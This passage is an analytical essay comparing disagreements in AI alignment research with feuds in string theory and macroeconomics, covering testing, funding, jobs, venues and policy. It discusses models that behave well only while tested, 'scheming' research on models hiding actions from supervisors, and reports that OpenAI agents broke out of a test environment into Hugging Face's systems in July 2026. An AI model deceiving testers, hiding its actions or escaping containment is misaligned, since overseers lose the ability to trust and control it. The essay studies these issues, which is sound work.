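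### Whether the effort is worth it

Soares doubts that such exercises are a good use of time. In *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, he explained why he did not want to spend many more hours on old disputes with people such as Christiano. One reader drew the opposite lesson from his estimates of the hours already spent, which the reader found surprisingly low for critical disagreements about the world's most important topic.

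Another commenter thought these disputes last because research on existential risk can't be fully experimental. People can run experiments on present systems, but they dispute how the results apply to far more powerful ones. If that is right, more discussion won't settle these disputes, and neither will many of the tests that opponents could agree on now. The same commenter rejected the idea that science advances only as opponents of new ideas die, so this was not an argument for waiting.

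*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, written by someone who works on the LessWrong site, says that people who expect to resolve a deep disagreement in 20 hours should think in years instead. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky never resolved their debate, but Christiano's 2018 essay helped others stop talking past each other. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, was at first sceptical of MIRI's approach to alignment but changed his views over several years. Karnofsky and Soares later wrote up one of their disagreements in public, and a reader called the write-up possibly the best example of its kind.

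The best general evidence comes from researchers who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of those surveyed said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned a theory, but they often learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. They had put a lot of work into these projects, so their own accounts may overstate the benefits.

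Soares is probably right that more discussion would seldom change the minds of the people involved. In the forecasting project, 22 people spent roughly 1,200 hours in total, if the medians are typical, and hardly changed their views. But the project is still useful to a legislator, because it found that many of the sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If other sceptics agree, a legislator can act on the danger before anyone has settled which estimate is right.

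## Which features of these cases alignment research shares

Conditions in a field can keep opponents from agreeing even when they are willing to work together. In string theory and macroeconomics, those conditions included whether anyone could test the claims, who paid the researchers, where they published, whether one side dominated, and how urgently governments wanted an answer.

| Feature | String theory | Macroeconomics | Alignment |
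|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | None that is decisive | Constant data, rare natural experiments | Many on present systems, with disputed relevance to later ones |
| Money | Mostly public grants and universities | Universities and central banks | One very large donor, and the AI companies |
| Jobs | Tenured posts, hard to get | Tenured posts and central banks | Companies and non-profits, few with tenure |
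| Venues | Preprints, journals, conferences | Journals and conferences | Forums, preprints, company reports, some conferences |
| Balance of power | One orthodoxy and outside critics | Two strong schools | One dominant approach, and critics with donors of their own |
| Demand for policy advice | Almost none | Constant | Growing |
| Time | No deadline | No final deadline, but recessions can't wait | A few years, according to some researchers |

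### Tests on systems that exist

Alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem before it appears. One of them has compared this to curing a disease that nobody has caught yet. A doctor in that position can't examine patients or test drugs, so she has to reason from similar diseases. Alignment researchers can experiment on present AI systems, which gives them more data than string theorists have. But the systems that worry them most don't exist, and findings from present systems may not apply to them. Macroeconomists have the same difficulty with forecasts, which they know as the Lucas critique: a pattern may break when the conditions behind it change.

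Some researchers have instead proved that, in simple models with certain symmetries, most variants of a goal favour actions such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The proof covers the whole range of possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random, so two people can accept it and still disagree about how dangerous a trained system will be.

A claim of safety is also harder to test than a claim of ability, because showing safety means showing that something will not happen. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on each task will get through 1,000 tasks without a serious failure about 37% of the time. Testers need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million. Even then, the result holds only if the test tasks resemble the ones the system will meet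 later. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* mentions that designers of airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It does not propose a similar target for alignment, which lacks the accident statistics needed to make such a number meaningful.

Testers also have to consider that an AI might behave well because it is being tested. *Epistemic Norms* says that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", but this is true only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is deceptive, and that honest models pass her test 99% of the time and deceptive ones 90% of the time. A pass lowers her estimate only to 28%, while a failure raises it to 81%. If deceptive models passed more often, a pass would raise her estimate, but a failure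 would have to lower it. She cannot consistently become more suspicious after either result.

Research on "scheming", in which a model hides what it is doing from its supervisors, shows how one result can support several views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a 2025 paper warning that this research may be repeating the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes fifty years ago. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously, but points out that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers reporting it, and that worried people may read too much into what a model does. Readers who accept the reports can still draw different conclusions from them. Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems would attempt deception before they were good at it, and a model that schemes clumsily and gets caught fits that prediction. It also fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's view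 that training does not reliably produce the aims that developers want.

More results of this kind may not help. If testers catch fewer models scheming next year, training may have worked, or the models may have become better at hiding it. This is close to Harry Collins's regress, since testers need a reliable detector to measure how much scheming there is, but need to know how much there is to judge the detector. Researchers can partly escape this by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether a method catches it. Joseph Weber's critics did something similar when they fed artificial pulses into their detectors. Collins's reply applies here too, because the check helps only if real scheming resembles the planted kind.

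Unlike string theorists, alignment researchers who disagree can settle many questions about present systems by experiment. But they can't settle their main question this way until they agree on which findings should carry over to more capable systems.

### Who pays

Money for AI safety is highly concentrated. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grants platform, add up to about $566 million in grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of that, or 72%. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, about 54% of it from Coefficient. Manifund warns that many of its figures are guesses and that it counts some money twice. The figures also cover AI safety as a whole and leave out what companies spend on their own researchers.

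Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) objects that the foundation gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other donor. That is true of most of the donors on Manifund's list, but the second largest in 2025 gave $60 million, about a seventh as much as Coefficient Giving.

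The field depends on one fortune slightly more than the largest donor's share suggests. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that another donor group, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main round of 2026. Few people decide where this money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, says that a new member of Coefficient's AI team would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

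Lee Smolin worried about physicists who needed ten or more favourable letters to get a permanent post. An alignment researcher may need to convince only one grantmaker, which makes it easier to fund an odd idea but also easier for one person's taste to shape a field. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says the foundation funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. An outsider can't check this from the list of grants, because it omits rejected applicants. Smolin's complaint about hiring also lacked information about who was turned down.

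Donors can also affect the tone of a feud. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. If other donors adopt the same rule, researchers may become more polite without agreeing more.

### Who employs the researchers

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of alignment researchers who work for AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts staff by organisation, including 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, which both test AI systems. But a commenter pointed out that the count included Google DeepMind and left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to a summary of her column, she counted about 373 safety staff at four companies,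 some 200 of them at OpenAI. Dividing one count by the other would not give a meaningful share, because they use different definitions and overlap.

People in the field disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher. In a recent forum discussion of the claim that almost nobody works on alignment, one researcher replied that a few hundred people do. The disagreement was mainly about whether improving present models counts as alignment work. Still, if the figure for OpenAI is roughly right, its safety staff is about four times as large as METR's and Apollo's combined.

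A tenured physicist or economist can change her mind without losing her salary, though she may lose grants and friends. The pressure falls mostly on people without tenure. A company can dismiss an alignment researcher at any point in her career, and it can decide what she publishes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but they fit the press policy described by a former member of DeepMind's communications staff.

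Company researchers may not notice a conflict of interest when one project serves both their employer and alignment research. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that a colleague at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a system that let a language model search the internet, partly as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The argument about honesty may have been sincere and even correct, but researchers have less reason to look for flaws in such an argument when their employer profits from the project.

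Non-profits are freer from the companies, but not completely independent of the AI industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood depends on Coefficient, and that much of the next wave of money for such groups will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fell, there would be less money for scrutinising the companies. The shift to that money is still a forecast, and Coefficient's present wealth comes mainly from Facebook. But the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is already the second-largest donor on Manifund's list for 2026, so the field, which has relied on one donor, may come to rely on the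 AI industry instead.

This makes a refusal to concede harder to interpret than in the older cases, where tenured string theorists and economists could concede without risking their jobs. A company researcher's concession that hurts the company deserves extra weight because it goes against the researcher's own interest, as Carlo Rovelli's admission about loop quantum gravity did.

### Forums and journals

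Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, on its more selective offshoot the Alignment Forum, as preprints, or on company websites. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, also pointed to speed, saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

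Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues see these habits as part of a larger pattern. For *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they studied the field's forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) have merged into one community, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads papers from the same forums in her spare time. The summary of a podcast with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, more bluntly describes a community sustained by urgency that it keeps reproducing.

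Ahmed and her colleagues are right to warn that someone who meets the same claim in a reading group, a forecast and a paper may take it for three pieces of evidence when all three come from one source. But an account of how people came to believe something can't show that they are wrong, since a medical student also gets her friends, her career and most of her beliefs about disease from one institution. The study also treats AI safety as a single community, which puts Yudkowsky and Christiano on the same side, so it is of little use for understanding feuds between them.

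When somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which addressed the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to follow, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was a suggestion for better formatting. Three comments are too few to show that the community ignores outsiders, and some insiders have made similar criticisms since. Even Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published a long article on the field's insularity, including complaints from language researchers that newcomers rediscover existing methods.

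In *Epistemic Norms*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He concludes that such checks can't be common. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence for this, and the measure is harsh, because a paper that reports something new can hardly cite a replication that nobody has done yet. He would have learned more by looking for replications published later, and by doing the same for ten economics papers for comparison.

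A count of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences suggests that the field is becoming less closed. A language model classified every accepted paper from its title and abstract, and the share it classed as AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in the two conferences held so far in 2026. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the field's own organisations or donors. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 whose text was available did, though the search will have missed some links. Researchers from outside are therefore writing most of the new papers. Safety papers are spread unevenly across topics, however. Of the 2,328 published over the whole period, 657 were mainly about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and only nine were about control, the problem of getting useful work safely from a model that might be hostile.

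Preprints are probably not the main obstacle to settling the feud, since string theorists relied on them long before alignment researchers did. Forums have an advantage because objections appear below the original post, much as the National Bureau of Economic Research printed critics' comments alongside the papers from its yearly conference. But the bureau's organisers chose the critics and could make sure the other school was represented, whereas a forum post gets replies only from people who already read the forum.

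### One orthodoxy or two schools

Outsiders often describe two opposing groups in AI research. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) contrasts AI ethics with AI safety, and notes that people sometimes treat alignment as a third camp. The division resembles the one between freshwater and saltwater macroeconomists, except that those economists were explaining the same recessions. Ethicists and safety researchers mostly study different harms, so both could be right.

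Within alignment, the balance of power is closer to string theory's. Most of the safety papers at the big conferences concern present models, and only 27 of the 2,328 were mainly about agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems that MIRI long favoured. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so the real imbalance is smaller. Berger wrote in his letter that by early 2025 the main obstacles to technical safety work were money and talent, no longer a lack of useful research paradigms. The largest donor has in effect decided that the field is past the stage Kuhn described. Yudkowsky would not agree that useful paradigms exist, and some of the field's founders think it has barely started.

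Ngo calls the dominant approach "pragmatic alignment" and blames Christiano for part of its success. Christiano had predicted that people could build very capable AI without new insights into the nature of intelligence. As the prediction came to look right, Ngo says, people took it as support for the strategy of OpenAI, where Christiano worked. This is an easy mistake, but being right about how AI will develop doesn't make someone right about whether to help develop it. Paul Romer had described a similar pattern in macroeconomics, where colleagues deferred to leaders who had earned respect for real advances.

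Alignment's critics have influence over funding, unlike the string theory critic Peter Woit, who could only urge funders to cut support. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ngo are among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme listed by Manifund that expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Jaan Tallinn, who put $34 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. The critics also helped to found the field, so its members can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who never understood it.

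A settlement is less likely in AI safety than in macroeconomics because the two sides depend on each other less. Freshwater and saltwater economists had to publish in the same journals, and neither school could ignore the other's referees. AI companies don't need Yudkowsky's approval to build anything, and he doesn't need their money. Each side gains more by persuading legislators, donors and new recruits than by persuading the other, so the argument is likely to become increasingly public.

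### Advice before agreement

Governments are now in a similar position with AI to that of central bankers, who had to set interest rates while economists argued. No comparable decisions depended on string theorists. Ahmed and colleagues observe that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the AI safety community for solutions. Christiano went to work for the US government, where Transformer describes him as head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TNW reports that Berger told Semafor that government institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff, and that donors can pay for safeguards until regulators are ready.

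Policy helped to settle part of the dispute in macroeconomics, because Paul Volcker's high interest rates produced evidence that academic debate could not. AI policy may instead make the dispute over AI risk harder to settle. If governments stop companies from building superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, supporters of the ban will say that it worked and opponents will say that there was never any danger. If governments allow it, a good outcome would show that the pessimists were wrong about at least that system, but the outcome Yudkowsky expects would kill everyone who could learn from it.

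Smaller measures are more informative. For example, governments could require companies to report accidents, then compare the reports with what the companies' own tests had predicted. Researchers could also compare countries with different rules, as economists compare countries with different central banks. Legislators who want to narrow the dispute could favor measures that produce such evidence, even when a blunter rule would be easier to write.

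When governments seek advice, an adviser who admits that her colleagues disagree may lose influence to one who sounds certain. The people governments hear from may therefore be more confident than the field as a whole.

### A shortage of time

String theorists have argued for about forty years without anyone suffering for the delay, but some alignment researchers expect decisive AI systems within a few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects general AI to take off in the next two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Berger had long half-expected progress to slow, but he admitted in his letter that people who predicted a short wait had been much more accurate than he had. His foundation now has a team preparing for that possibility.

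If they are right, the field can't rely on a new generation to replace stubborn leaders, but its balance of opinion can change as it grows. Suppose 100 researchers are split 70 to 30 and 200 newcomers arrive, 80 joining the larger side and 120 the smaller. The field is then evenly split, even though nobody has changed their mind. Alignment is growing fast enough for this to matter. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

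Whether growth helps depends on how newcomers form their opinions. A student who compares the arguments before choosing a mentor brings some independent judgement to the field, while one who takes a mentor's side because the mentor offered a place adds to that side's numbers without adding evidence for it. MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, so mentors also have a good deal of choice among students.

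Alignment researchers disagree about the deadline itself. Those who expect little time have good reason to skip slow reviews and look for allies instead. If they are wrong, they will have weakened the habits a field needs for a long argument. They could limit the damage by writing down dated predictions, which takes an afternoon and is useful however much time is left.

### Smolin's list again

Romer applied Smolin's seven traits of string theorists to macroeconomists, and a critic could easily apply them to alignment researchers too. The table gives some evidence for and against the comparison.

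| Trait | Evidence that it fits alignment | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Great confidence and a sense of being an elite | Ngo writes that no community of similar size thinks about its impact so earnestly | Many members doubt that the field is making progress |
| Unusual agreement, led by a few people | Many followed Christiano towards work on present systems | Estimates of catastrophe run from about 5% to near certainty |
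| Identification with the group | Some members work, live and socialise mainly with each other | Some have publicly changed sides on whether to race |
| A sharp line between members and other experts | The Alignment Forum admits people whom existing members trust | Outsiders write most of the new conference papers on safety |
| Little interest in outsiders' work | Newcomers rediscover known methods, according to language researchers | The largest donor paid for long discussions with sceptical forecasters |
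| Reading evidence in the way that suits the group | Critics say researchers over-interpret signs of scheming | Nine of the ten papers that Navaie read discussed their limitations |
| Too little appetite for intellectual risk | Most papers study present models | Donors also support small, speculative projects in theory |

Someone could write a damaging article from the left-hand evidence or a reassuring one from the right-hand evidence. Neither column shows how much of a trait is too much. The second trait, excessive agreement, fits especially badly, because the group's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of nearly twenty. A critic could fairly reply that members still agree catastrophe is likely enough to worry about.

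Smolin's list also fits some healthy groups. Scientists who study whether vaccines cause autism are confident, agree with each other to an unusual degree, and take little interest in outsiders' opinions. They distinguish sharply between themselves and self-appointed experts, and they seldom consider that they may be wrong about the main question. They behave this way because the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism is overwhelming, but an opponent of vaccines could still use most of Smolin's list against them.

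Smolin tried to allow for this by objecting to agreement that went beyond the evidence and to belief in exaggerated results. But applying those two traits requires judging how strong the evidence is, which is what the two sides disagree about. The other five traits describe how confident people usually behave when they belong to a successful group. The list will therefore convince only people who already think alignment research is mistaken, and it will seem rude to everyone else.

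### Famous feuds and convenient analogies

The main objection to the comparison is that string theory and macroeconomics are well known because their feuds were notorious. Most scientific disagreements end without a popular book about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 controversies settle quietly and ten become entrenched. If writers cover 5% of the quiet ones and 80% of the entrenched ones, about 64% of the controversies people read about will be entrenched, compared with 10% of all controversies. Anyone who estimated alignment's prospects from famous cases would therefore be far too pessimistic.

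People can also choose the case that suits them. A critic of alignment research can cite string theory, where a confident group dominated a field for decades without a decisive test, while a defender can cite the geologists who argued about the rocks of Devon and agreed within about ten years. "Lessons from a Chimp" compares scheming research to the study of ape language, an example of embarrassing failure. A writer who wanted to reassure people could have chosen a science whose early claims looked just as doubtful and turned out to be right.

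A recent forum argument about alignment shows how little historical examples settle. One commenter claimed that since the eighteenth century every major science had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding. Another offered general relativity as a counterexample, since Einstein worked it out largely from theory. The first replied that this was a well-known exception, and that he had not counted relativity as a major branch of science. They then discussed nuclear reactors, and others joined in to discuss stealth aircraft. Each example led to a new dispute about whether it counted, and the participants came little closer to agreeing about alignment.

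This objection means the cases can't be used to estimate how likely the feuds in alignment are to end well, or how long they will last. It is less of a problem for comparisons between the cases. String theory and macroeconomics were both notorious, so notoriety can't explain why economists narrowed their disagreement more. Economists had natural experiments and a conference where opponents had to meet, but two cases can't show which advantage mattered more, or whether some other difference was responsible.

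The cases can also help identify what to look for in alignment. Suppose a critic says the field is like string theory because its donors reward conformity. Someone with access to the donors' records could check this by comparing the applications they accepted with those they refused. If the refused applicants were just as well qualified but disagreed with the donors more often, the critic would have a strong case, even if Smolin had been wrong about string theory. Without such a pattern, the resemblance to string theory would not be enough to support the claim.
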